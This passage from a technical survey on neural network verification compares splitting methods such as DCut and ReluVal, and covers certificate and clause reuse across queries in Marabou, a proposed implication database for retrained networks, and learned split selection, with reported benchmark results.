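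For deeper neurons, the boundary isn't a straight line. Bound propagation places the pre-activation between two linear functions of the input, and DCut uses them to make up to three subproblems. For example, if the pre-activation lies between x − 0.1 and x + 0.1, the neuron is active where x ≥ 0.1, inactive where x ≤ −0.1, and undecided in the strip between. The procedure is sound, but it isn't guaranteed to finish because of such strips.

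On ACAS Xu, Hjort and Rezine compared DCut with ReluVal, a 2018 verifier that halves input ranges. DCut needed fewer subproblems on 93.5% of the queries. For one query about property 3, it verified 64 subproblems, while ReluVal verified 33,000. But DCut was faster on only 11.6% of the queries, because every cut requires solving linear programs to check that the new region isn't empty and to find its limits. It still answered about nine in ten queries in under 10 seconds. The comparison shows that better cuts make a smaller tree, but ReluVal is too old a baseline to show whether DCut competes with current verifiers.

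### Carrying phases beyond one subproblem

A verifier normally discards a phase it finds during its search when it discards the subproblem. To keep the phase longer, the verifier has to record why and where it holds.

*Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* provides such a record by storing certificates for neurons' phases, a method it calls certified stabilisation. The rule for merging branches extends this to lookahead, because the certificates for the two halves of a region together prove the merged bound.

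The paper goes too far when it adds that a merged bound can be reused globally. For example, if a neuron has pre-activation x and the region from 0 to 1 is split at x = 0.5, the lower bounds on x in the two halves are 0 and 0.5, so the neuron is active throughout that region. But it isn't active throughout the whole domain from −1 to 1, because x can be negative there. The paper's own rule for sharing bounds would exclude this bound, since it requires shared bounds to hold on the whole domain. The paper proposes experiments but reports no results.

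A verifier can also reuse implications between phases from an earlier query, provided that the new query is at least as strict. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, a SAT solver stores these implications as clauses. After each split in Marabou, unit propagation on the clauses either shows that the current combination of phases has already failed or fixes further phases.

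Clause reuse was tested on sequences of related queries. One task was to find how far an MNIST image can change before the network labels it differently, which takes queries at several distances. With a time limit on each task, reuse raised the number of images solved from 160 to 185 out of 1,000 and cut the average time from 316 to 234 seconds. Another task involved 491 queries about a controller for docking spacecraft. When a query timed out, the verifier halved the input domain and passed its clauses on to both halves. Reuse cut the average time from 84 to 44 seconds, even though the inherited clauses closed a branch or fixed a phase fewer than twice per query on average.

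Reuse is riskier when the network itself changes, for example after retraining, because an implication that held for the old weights may fail for the new ones. POSTECH's *Utilization of Activation Property for Efficient Incremental Neural Network Verification* describes a project at the South Korean university to store such implications in a database and apply them to similar networks. A typical entry would be that if one given neuron is active and another is inactive, a third can't be active. As of October 2025, the researchers were still working on an efficient way to reduce each implication to its essential conditions and had published no results.

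Swisa and Katz reuse experience from earlier queries rather than facts derived from them. They use reinforcement learning to train a program to choose Marabou's splits on about 5% of the queries in a set, then run it on the rest. On ACAS Xu this reduced the average time by 6% to 56%, depending on the set of queries and the splitting rule they compared it with. Training took about two hours. The program's choices don't need a certificate, because the verifier still checks both cases of every split, so a bad choice only makes the search longer.
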